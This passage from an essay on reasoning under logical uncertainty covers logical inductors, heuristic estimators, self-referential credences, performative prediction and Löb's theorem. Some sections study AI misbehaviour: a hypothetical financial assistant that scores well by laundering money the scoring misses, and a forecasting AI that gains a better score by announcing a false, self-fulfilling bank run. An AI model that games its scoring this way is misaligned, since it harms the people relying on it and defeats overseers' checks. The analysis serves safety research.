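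Both methods are slow. Suppose the answer to the n-th question arrives on day 10ⁿ. A comparison that starts with question 1 gets its answer on day 10. The next question it can use is question 10, whose answer arrives on day 10^10, so after ten billion days it has two results. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor derive bounds of this kind for EvOp and comment that calling them "weak" is an understatement.

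### What does a logical inductor guarantee today?

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you change its prices on finitely many days, so its prices for the first million years could be nonsense. When Garrabrant and colleagues write that an inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner", they mean that from some day onwards, its price on day n for the n-th sentence is accurate, but there is no limit on how late that starts.

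Within these terms, an inductor that will eventually learn a pattern learns it early. Suppose an efficient program lists sentences, and the inductor eventually raises each one's price to at least 0.9. Then for any margin, however small, the n-th sentence's price on day n is at least 0.9 minus that margin for all large enough n.

No implementation can provide general deadlines. Suppose a program could tell us, for any sentence φ and any margin, a day after which the price of φ must stay within that margin of 1 if φ is a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem:

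1. Search for a proof of φ and follow its price at the same time.
2. If a proof turns up, φ is a theorem.
3. If the price is too low after one of the deadlines, φ is not a theorem.

One of these must happen, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem tends to a limit below 1. But no program can decide in general whether a sentence is a theorem of arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines.

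This leaves room for deadlines in special cases, and for a study of how much faster prices converge when an inductor computes for longer each day, a trade-off that Garrabrant and colleagues left open. They did not specify even the running time of their own algorithm, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm goes through traders and fractions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists two gaps in the theory that matter for predicting real systems: it puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, and it gives no estimate of how much computation a given task requires.

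### Choosing what to compute

A logical inductor spreads its effort over every sentence, but a reasoner making a decision has to choose which computations to run. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies agents that face a series of decisions and learn only the reward of the option they chose. The options can include running computations. For example, each round might offer a prize for saying whether a new, remote digit of π is odd or even, with the prize shrinking while the agent thinks.

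| Option | Prize if right | Chance of being right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | $1.00 | 50% | $0.50 |
| Run a quick program, then answer | $0.75 | 80% | $0.60 |
| Compute the digit, then answer | $0.55 | 100% | $0.55 |

Good's theorem would recommend the quick program to someone who already knew these percentages. The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues have to learn its value from experience. In each round an agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, and it also considers a set of efficiently computable hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

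1. Its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and in these tests the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The hypothesis "compute the digit" promises $0.55 and always delivers it. No test can discredit it, so from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least $0.55. The hypothesis "run the quick program" might promise $0.59. If the program's mistakes are unrelated to when the agent runs the tests, the rewards exceed the promises on average, so the estimate must rise to at least $0.59. The same holds for any promise below $0.60. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn $0.60 per round in the long run. Unless some efficient method can identify when another option would do better,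 the agent can do this only by running the quick program in nearly every round. A hypothesis that promises $0.90 for guessing fails its tests, so the agent may ignore it.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that one with a bad record can still be tested occasionally. In their example, the i-th hypothesis receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. All the allowances in the first million rounds add up to about 24, and this total also limits the agent's total overestimate over those rounds, which gives a guarantee at a finite time.

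Finding a good hypothesis can take much longer. If the current winners bid 0.5 and all hypotheses start with nothing, the tenth hypothesis on the list needs more than 10^21 rounds of allowances to outbid them. Other allowance schedules could shorten this wait, but an infinite list requires some order of priority.

The agent needs a computing budget only slightly larger than that of its hypotheses. If they run in time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent needs g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. An equal budget is not enough, because one of the hypotheses could then calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis, which violates the second condition.

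These agents aim only at the current round's reward, so they learn to run a program that brings an immediate reward but have no reason to prove a lemma that would be useful next week. The theory also does not require coherent credences, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could require them.

Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory can state how best to spend ten hours of computing on a given problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. They ask only that agents learn from repeated decisions. In the 1990s, Stuart Russell and coauthors had proposed a more direct standard, bounded optimality, under which the best agent is the program that performs best among all those a given machine can run. This standard applies from the first decision, but someone has to find that program, and the designer's computing time is limited too.

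## How should evidence short of proof count?

Nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mathematicians are confident that it is true, partly because they have checked many cases. They also look at whether a conjecture's consequences hold, and at what would be true if the primes were scattered at random.

### Consequences and checked cases

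In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. (2026) describes a mathematician's opinions as a network of confidences in statements, linked by implications. Proving a consequence of a conjecture raises confidence in the conjecture. Checking a special case can also raise it, even though logic already determined the result.

As with the white swans, learning that a consequence C of a conjecture H is true divides the credence in H by the earlier credence in C, so C is strong evidence only if it had seemed quite likely to be false. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in H and 0.55 in C should raise their credence in H to 0.91 when C is proved. If their credence in C was already 0.95, they should raise their credence in H only to 0.53.

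Checked cases work in the same way, and a random model can show which cases matter. About one in ln n of the numbers near n is prime. There are 5,000 ways to split 10,000 into two parts, and if primes were random, each split would have at least a 1/85 chance of consisting of two primes. We would expect at least 59 such splits, and the chance of finding none would be below 10^-25. That chance is even lower for larger numbers, and the chances for all the even numbers above 10,000 add up to less than 10^-23. A laptop can check the even numbers up to 10,000 in moments. After that, almost the only reason left for doubt is that the model may be wrong.

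### Counting twin primes

The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, shows how to build and correct such a model.

1. Treat "n is prime" as having a chance of 1/ln n.
2. Presume that "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" are independent. The chance of both is then about 1/ln² n.
3. Add up these chances for all n up to N. The total is about 946 for N = 100,000, and it grows without limit as N grows. If independent events have chances that add up to infinity, infinitely many of the events happen with probability 1.

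Step 2 needs a correction, because n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even. They are both odd half the time, while two independent numbers would both be odd only a quarter of the time, so the estimate has to double. The prime 3 works in the other direction. For one n in three, neither n nor n + 2 is divisible by 3, compared with 4/9 for independent numbers, so the estimate shrinks by a factor of 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and in general an odd prime q contributes a factor of 1 − 1/(q − 1)². All the factors together multiply the estimate by about 1.32. Casselman, in *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?*, compares the corrected formula with actual counts:

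| Pairs up to | Actual number | Estimate without correction | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 205 | 162 | 214 |
| 50,000 | 705 | 547 | 723 |
| 100,000 | 1,224 | 946 | 1,249 |

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) distinguishes two reasons to be unsure of such an estimate. One is chance. The model predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but none or three would not be surprising. The other is that somebody may notice a pattern that overturns the estimate. The three steps above also "show" that n and n + 1 are both prime for infinitely many n, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A sensible credence has to include the risk of a missed pattern, which the model's probability of 1 leaves out.

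The random model also helps answer how much progress on gaps between primes should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture. Zhang first bounded the gap at 70 million, and later work cut this to 246. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), reports that the bound then fell three times within a week. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann reached 240, an AI system from Axiom Math reached 212, and OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 186. These proofs are remarkable, but they are weak evidence for the conjecture because, under the random model, a bound of 186 was already almost certain. Someone with a credence of 0.97 in the conjecture and 0.99 in the bound of 186 should raise the first to 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, once the bound is proved.

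Random models have a good record in number theory. If each number n were prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others, the count of primes up to x would typically differ from its expected value by about √x, up to logarithmic factors. The Riemann hypothesis limits the error for the actual primes to about the same size. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

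Christiano, Neyman and Xu sampled problems from a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and estimate that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They place limited trust in these figures because, without a precise standard, it is hard to tell how often one could build an equally convincing argument for something false. Corrections add to the difficulty, since people who may pick any true property of the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with that property can reach whatever conclusion they like.

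### Programs that weigh arguments

A proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until someone supplies a valid proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a similar program, called a heuristic estimator, for arguments weaker than proof. This hypothetical algorithm takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It doesn't search for arguments, but it revises its guess when someone supplies a new one.

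By default, it presumes independence. Unless an argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, it estimates XY as the product of its estimates of X and Y. For example, the widely used function SHA-256 scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can try all 2^256 possible 256-bit inputs to check whether any of them produces an output of all 0s. If the output bits behave like independent coin tosses, each input has a 1/2^256 chance of producing all 0s. If the inputs are also independent of one another, the chance that none of them does is almost exactly 1/e. The credence that such an input exists should therefore be about 0.63, and this figure does not depend on having seen the answers to similar questions.

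An estimator should also get constants right, estimate a sum as the total of its estimates for the parts, and respect proofs. Its estimates should not change when it is given irrelevant arguments, or when arguments are reordered or repeated. Christiano, Neyman and Xu know of no algorithm that does all this. Simple candidates fail, such as the rule that takes the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. Let A and B be two bits about which nobody can prove anything. The midpoint rule gives 1/2 for AB, and also for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the products add up to 1, since exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0.

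Another candidate treats every gate in a logic circuit as independent. In one small circuit with three input bits, the output is 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates outputs 1. Each of those gates outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so the candidate's estimate for the final output being 1 is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 0.47. The true probability is 0.25, because the two gates share an input and usually agree. Someone could point this out in an argument, but it is hard to find a general rule for using such arguments. The best rule that Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe sometimes produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

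### Errors nobody could have predicted

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it is 78, the correct sum.

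Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. The simplest version of the requirement is iterated estimation. If Π′ is a part of Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Before seeing the proof about √101, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90. If it expected 90.5, it should have moved to 90.5 already.

Error orthogonality requires more. For any quantity X, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

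G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

No estimate the estimator could already have made should help to predict its remaining error. Suppose Y is the sum of two unknown digits, and an estimator that learns the first digit, d, guesses 2d, as if the second digit had to be the same. Before it learns d, its expected guess is 9, which is right, so checking iterated estimation does not reveal the problem. But if d is 9, it guesses 18 when 13.5 would be better, and if d is 0, it guesses 0 when 4.5 would be better. The error (Y minus the guess) is therefore predictable from d, and the average of error times d is −8.25 instead of 0.

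Both conditions concern an estimator's guesses about its own output, which makes them awkward to use. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions of this form and copying its current estimate, without being any better at mathematics. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore also try a condition they call accuracy, which replaces the outer guess with a real average over many problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

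E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0,

where E is the average over the chosen problems. This is the case exactly when adding a multiple of X to f would not reduce the average squared error. Kosoy's optimal estimators meet a similar condition for everything an efficient program can compute, while here the estimator only has to take account of the arguments it has received.

Suppose the problems have the form Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3b is right on average, and its error, 2a, is unrelated to its own value. But it is not accurate with respect to a, because the average of the error times a is 2 rather than 0. Adding 2a to the estimator removes the error.

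### Two estimates that are hard to combine

Combining arguments is easy in that example but can be very hard in others. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study the average product of n random numbers that follow a joint normal (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0. To calculate it, we list every way of dividing the numbers into pairs, multiply the covariances of the pairs in each division, and add up the results. Four numbers have three divisions, while twenty have more than 650 million. An argument might cover a large subset of the divisions that is regular enough for a program to add up quickly.

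If two arguments each cover s divisions and share t of them, the best weighted sum over random covariances gives each partial total a weight of s/(s + t). Both weights are 1 when there is no overlap and 1/2 when the overlap is complete, which avoids counting everything twice. An estimator therefore needs the value of t. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that calculating the overlap is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical puzzle. They conjecture that no efficient method of any kind can combine such arguments with perfect accuracy. Sampling gives an approximate answer, but it can take exponentially long when the arguments are nearly redundant.

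Their other problem is the permanent of a square table of numbers. To find it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all such choices. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Presuming independence in different ways gives quick estimates of 10.5 from the row totals alone, 12 from the column totals, and 12.5 from the grand total. A natural way to combine them is 10.5 × 12/12.5 = 10.08, which is very close to the true value.

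But this formula is not accurate in the sense defined above. The weighted sum that is accurate over tables of random normal numbers has a worse flaw. It can be negative for a table with no negative entries, even though the permanent of such a table cannot be. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues conclude that accuracy is the wrong way to define unpredictable errors precisely, partly because the choice of problems to average over is arbitrary, but they have no replacement that satisfies them.

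Selected arguments are another unsolved problem. If someone computes only the positive terms of a long sum, it is unclear whether an estimator should accept the result or account for the selection. Demski's troll exploited the same weakness with true theorems. Arguments can also mislead by chance, without biased selection. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has moved the estimate further from it.

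### The argument or its record?

A logical inductor instead gives weight to methods of prediction that have done well, whatever reasoning lies behind them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu point out that it would not raise its credence in the twin prime conjecture just from seeing the argument above. It would come to trust arguments of this type after they had predicted enough other results.

The argument for twin primes gives a specific number, 1,249 pairs below 100,000, without needing a list of similar problems with known answers. But only a record of past arguments can show how often arguments like it fail because of a pattern nobody has noticed. If, for example, 2% of comparable arguments had failed, a credence of 0.98 in the conjecture would be reasonable even though its probability under the model is 1. Deciding which past arguments are comparable takes judgement about the arguments themselves.

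### Must a coincidence have an explanation?

Heuristic estimators would be of limited use if many mathematical facts were true for no reason that could be given in an argument. In 2023, the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the work on heuristic estimators, has turned his proposal into a conjecture about computation.

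The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. A random reversible circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has 2^20 inputs that end in ten zeros, and each has a chance of about 1/2^10 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would therefore expect about 1,024 inputs to do so. A circuit where none did would be an extraordinary coincidence, with a chance of roughly 10^-445 if the outputs were independent. According to the conjecture, every circuit where none do has some structure that explains why. More exactly, there is an efficient checker that accepts every such circuit when given a suitable short piece of advice, while for 99% of random circuits no advice will make it accept.

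The 99% figure makes the conjecture much weaker than one that required proofs. If the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the advice would amount to a short proof, and most complexity theorists doubt that short proofs always exist for such claims.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks. For this version to make sense, random networks must behave like random functions. Using an approximation for very wide networks, the paper finds that a random network's outputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is not a straight line and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The S-shaped function tanh meets both conditions, but the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, fails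 the second because its average is about 0.4. Making the remaining dependence exponentially small may require exponentially wide networks. The paper takes no position on whether its conjecture is true.

Heuristic estimators are mainly intended for use on neural networks. If a network gives a dangerous output for one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs will probably miss it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues hope to estimate the rate from an argument about the network's internal workings, without having to wait for an example. Another idea is to find an argument that explains why a network does well on its training data, then check whether the same argument predicts that it will do well on a new input. If the network does well there but the argument doesn't predict it, the network may have succeeded for a different reason. For instance, a financial assistant might score well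 on one task by laundering money that the scoring fails to detect. These remain proposals, since nobody has an estimator that could carry them out.

### Two hardness hypotheses that failed

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to 0. The standard method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. For decades, computer scientists used as working hypotheses the claims that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with methods that lower the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

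The hypotheses had rested on three kinds of evidence. Decades of effort had produced only speedups too small to change the exponents. Researchers had also found reductions, which turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another, showing that many problems with no known fast algorithm were equivalent to 3SUM or APSP. Finally, they had proved that certain restricted kinds of algorithm could not do better.

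But there had been warning signs. One of the restricted models counts only the comparisons an algorithm makes and ignores the work of deciding which ones to make. If each comparison may involve only three of the numbers, 3SUM needs about n² comparisons. Several years before the refutation, researchers had shown that about n log² n are enough if each may involve six. For a million numbers, that is roughly 400 million instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. The proof for three numbers was therefore better evidence about the restriction than about the problem. Answers to 3SUM and APSP, whether yes or no, could also be verified unusually quickly. The hypotheses about CNF-SAT (the problem of satisfying a logical formula) and Orthogonal Vectors still stand, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that no comparable results exist for those two problems.

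Claude found the new algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptography that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead discovered how to solve that problem faster, in a session with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result, and Claude later verified the main theorems in the proof-checking language Lean. The algorithm modifies a 1982 matrix multiplication method so that it skips work needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success.

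Suppose a calibrated reasoner began with a credence of 0.5 that 3SUM had no faster algorithm. The more likely researchers were to find such an algorithm if there was one, the more their failed attempts should have raised that credence by 2025. If the chance of finding one was 50%, the credence should have risen to 0.67, and if the chance was 90%, it should have risen to 0.91.

Treating everyone who had worked on the equivalent problems as independent would overstate that chance, because they had read the same papers and used the same tools. If twenty groups each had an independent 20% chance of success, they would all fail only about 1% of the time, and the credence in hardness would be 0.99. With a 30% chance that a fast algorithm, if it existed, needed an idea that none of them would try, the credence falls to about 0.76. The presumption of independence fails here for much the same reason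 as in the circuit with a shared input.

A credence between 0.75 and 0.9 seems defensible, and 0.99 does not. The evidence also differed from the evidence for twin primes, because nobody had a model that predicted how many fast algorithms to expect, in the way that 1/ln n predicts how many primes to expect. There were only failed searches, which are weak evidence about places where nobody has looked. Still, one refutation can't show that a credence of 0.9 was badly calibrated. The many equivalent hypotheses that fell at the same time don't count as separate mistakes, because a single algorithm refuted them all.

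A person who bet on practical consequences would have done better. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, and the list would need about 10^376 numbers for the saving to reach half. These figures ignore constant factors, which are enormous in the new algorithm.

The refutation also affects problems for which there is no new algorithm. One is deciding whether any three of n points in the plane lie on a line. A fast method for this would also give a fast method for 3SUM, so the 3SUM hypothesis implied that the points problem was hard. The reduction does not work in the other direction, and the best known method for the points problem still takes about n² steps. Suppose that before the refutation someone had a credence of 0.90 in the 3SUM hypothesis and 0.95 that the points problem needs n² steps. Then they had a credence of 0.10 that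 the hypothesis was false, and 0.05 that it was false but the points problem was still hard. After the refutation, their credence that the points problem is hard should therefore fall from 0.95 to 0.05/0.10, or 0.5.

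## Can a reasoner hold sound credences about its own future outputs?

The truth of a claim about a reasoner's own future outputs may well depend on the reasoner's beliefs, and de Finetti's theorem does not cover such claims. By contrast, the existence of a fast algorithm for 3SUM does not depend on what anyone believes about it.

### A sentence about one's own credence

Let L be the sentence "my credence in L is below 0.5". If someone's credence in L is 0.3, then L is true. Anyone who knows their own credence can work that out, so they should raise it to 1. But a credence of 1 makes L false, so they should lower it to 0, which makes L true again. Any credence below 0.5 is too low because it makes L true, and any other credence is too high because it makes L false.

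*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts a case from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below one half, and she is bad at hiding her confidence. A program can face the same problem with the sentence "the credence that this program prints for this sentence tomorrow will be below 0.5". Numbers can encode programs and sentences, so this is a sentence of arithmetic, and running the program settles whether it is true. Campbell-Moore argues against banning such sentences, because a language without them could not express many ordinary general claims about credences.

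L also creates a conflict between coherence and self-knowledge. Suppose a coherent person is always certain what their credences are. If their credence in L is below 0.5, they are certain that it is, and therefore certain of L. If it is 0.5 or more, they are certain that L is false. Both cases are contradictory, so a coherent person must be at least slightly unsure of their credence in L.

### Accuracy when credences change the facts

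In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie argued that the usual accuracy test goes wrong for sentences like L. The test compares two sets of credences in every open world, including worlds that would not be actual if the person held those credences. Caie proposed scoring each set only in the world that would result from holding it. A credence below 0.5 in L makes L true, and any other credence makes it false, which gives these Brier scores:

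| Credence in L | Credence in "not L" | L is then | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | true | 1.125 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | true | 0.520 |
| 0.49 | 0 | true | 0.260 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.250 |

On Caie's view, the best credences are 0.5 in L and 1 in "not L", because they score 0.25 and no pair scores lower. These credences add up to 1.5. The best coherent pair scores 0.50. By the usual test, credences of 0.25 in L and 0.75 in "not L" dominate Caie's pair, because they score 0.125 less whether L is true or false. But someone who switched to them would make L true and get a score of 1.125 instead of 0.25.

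Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's test has stranger consequences than incoherence. The test recommends a credence of 0.5 in L but 0 in "L or L", although the two are plainly equivalent. It also gives no reason why credences should lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when the credence in it is between −1/4 and 1/2. If negative credences are allowed, the most accurate one is −1/4, because it makes the sentence false and is only 1/4 away from 0, the truth value of a false sentence.

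The recommendations also depend on the choice of score. One of Campbell-Moore's sentences is true if the credence in it is at most 0.5, or if that credence is at most 0.6 and the credence in its negation is at least 0.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, favors credences of 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation (a score of 0.20) over credences of 0.5 and 0 (0.25). The logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln(1 − d) to a credence at distance d from the truth value, favors the second pair (0.69 against 0.73). Both scores are proper, and both lead to coherence in the usual accuracy argument.

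In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr objects with a case where a belief makes itself true. A reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you can do it. Credences of 0 and 1 are sure to be perfectly accurate, while a credence of 0.5 always gets an inaccuracy score of 0.25. Greaves accepts that only the two extreme credences are rational here. Carr finds this implausible because the teacher's information favours neither success nor failure, so it can hardly require certainty of either.

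Joyce replies to Caie by distinguishing the act of adopting credences from the resulting state of mind. Taking a pill that makes you choose irrationally can be sensible if people reward that disposition, but the later choices are still irrational. Similarly, adopting Caie's pair of credences might be a sensible act that leads to an irrational state. Carr answers that this distinction does not help with the handstand case, where certainty is a coherent state of mind.

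Carr seems right that fitting the evidence and getting close to the truth are separate goals, which coincide only when credences don't affect the facts they are about. But as Carr acknowledges, if rational belief does not aim at accuracy, it is unclear why it matters that a rival set of credences would be more accurate in a world where the person doesn't hold it.

Campbell-Moore suggests that a person judge possible credences from the perspective of their present ones. If the person knows their own credence in L, this method never settles on an answer. Judged from a credence of 0.3, the best credence is 1, but judged from 1 it is 0, and judged from 0 it is 1 again. Betting gives no stable answer either, because the person loses money at every credence. At 0.5 or more, L is false, so a bookmaker can sell them a worthless ticket on L for at least 50 cents. At any lower credence, L is true,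 so the bookmaker can buy the ticket from them for less than 50 cents and collect a dollar. Campbell-Moore concludes that people should not bet at their credences in such cases.

### Scoring forecasts that influence events

The dispute matters in practice when someone uses a proper score to pay a forecaster or train an AI system. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. Let f(p) be the chance of an event once the forecaster has publicly given it probability p. An honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. If f is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. L has none, because f jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5.

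In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Forecast | Chance of a run after the forecast | Expected Brier score for "run" |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

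Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run are all honest. But the forecaster gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain, which is false and nearly ruins the bank. Events that are close to certain are easier to predict, so a forecaster that can influence events can improve its score by making them more certain.

Having only one honest forecast doesn't remove the problem. Oesterheld and Treutlein's group prove that for every strictly proper score there are cases with a single fixed point, and only a weak influence on events, where some other forecast earns a better expected score. If f is a random smooth function of a suitable kind, the best forecast almost never coincides with a fixed point, unless it is an extreme one such as 0 or 1. They also bound the error, which is at most

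(largest slope of f) × (largest slope of G) / (smallest curvature of G),

where G(q) is the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes q. With two outcomes and a limit on the slope of f, a designer can choose G to make this bound as small as they like. With three or more outcomes this is impossible. In simulations with the Brier score, errors above 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

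*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that proper scores can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of scores that avoids this in a model with audits. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies conditional forecasts for the same purpose. According to that paper, John McCarthy stated the missing assumption in 1956, which is that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

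Another remedy is to keep the forecaster from optimising its influence. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly retrains its AI to match the frequency of runs that followed its last forecast. If the first forecast is 50%, the next is 47.6% and later ones fall towards 10%, but if the first is 70%, the next is 71.8% and later ones rise towards 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining, prediction markets and some other learning methods lead to forecasts at or near fixed points. This makes the forecasts honest, but it doesn't ensure that they will settle at 10%, which would be better for the bank.

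### Proofs about one's own proofs

A reasoner that relies on proof also has trouble trusting its own future outputs. It might want to argue that whatever it proves tomorrow will be true, so that it can plan on those results today, but Löb's theorem limits such arguments. By this theorem, if Peano arithmetic or a stronger system of the usual kind proves "if A is provable in this system, then A is true", it already proves A.

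The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then A is true".

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it also proves "S is provable". From these two it derives A.
2. The system can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then A is provable".
3. By assumption it proves "if A is provable, then A is true". Together with step 2, this gives "if S is provable, then A is true".
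4. That sentence is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S. By step 1, it also proves A.

By Löb's theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic proves "if A is provable in this system, then A is true", it also proves A. A system that proved this for every sentence would therefore prove every sentence, including 1 + 1 = 3. *Math for AI safety* notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is a contradiction. Adding the axiom "whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true" to Peano arithmetic gives a stronger system, but that system still can't prove that whatever it proves itself is true.

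Löb's theorem can also be used to show that two programs will cooperate. FairBot is a program that reads another program's source code and cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. To see why, let A be "both FairBots cooperate". If A had a proof, each program would find the proof it needs and cooperate. Peano arithmetic can verify this, so by Löb's theorem it proves A. In a version by Andrew Critch, each program searches only proofs of at most k symbols, and two copies cooperate once k is large enough. *Math for AI safety* lists finding an explicit value for k as an open problem.

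### Knowing one's credences almost exactly

No formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, by Tarski's theorem, but a language can come very close to describing its own credences. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a probabilistic reflection principle. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

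They proved that some coherent credences satisfy it, even in a language that contains sentences like L.

The principle implies that Pr(L) = 0.5. If Pr(L) were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of L, which would make Pr(L) equal 1. If it were above 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that L is false, which would make Pr(L) equal 0. The reasoner is certain that Pr(L) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between any closer bounds on either side of 0.5, but has a credence of only 0.5 that it is below 0.5. If the principle also covered exact statements such as "Pr(L) = 0.5", the contradiction would return, because the reasoner would be certain that L is false. Without exact statements, a coherent reasoner can know its credences to any number of decimal places.

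This reasoner cannot meet Gaifman's condition. Any number below 0.5 is below it by at least 1/n for some whole number n, so the reasoner has a credence of 0.5 that such an n exists. But its credence for each particular n is 0. No program can compute these credences to arbitrary accuracy, because they are coherent with arithmetic. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) assigns some of these sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

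### How a market prices the sentence

For a logical inductor, L has a new version each day. Lₙ is the sentence "the price of Lₙ on day n is below 50 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Lₙ on day n tends to 50 cents as n grows.

This result depends on the rule that a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. Without the rule, a trader could gain at least 50 cents every day by buying a share below 50 cents and selling one at any other price. A trader that follows the rule might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and reduce its order steadily to zero as the price approaches 50 cents from either side. If the price kept returning to 45 cents, this trader would gain 55 cents each time, so the price must eventually stay close to the range from 49 to 51 cents. Other traders use narrower ranges, and together they force the price towards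 50 cents.

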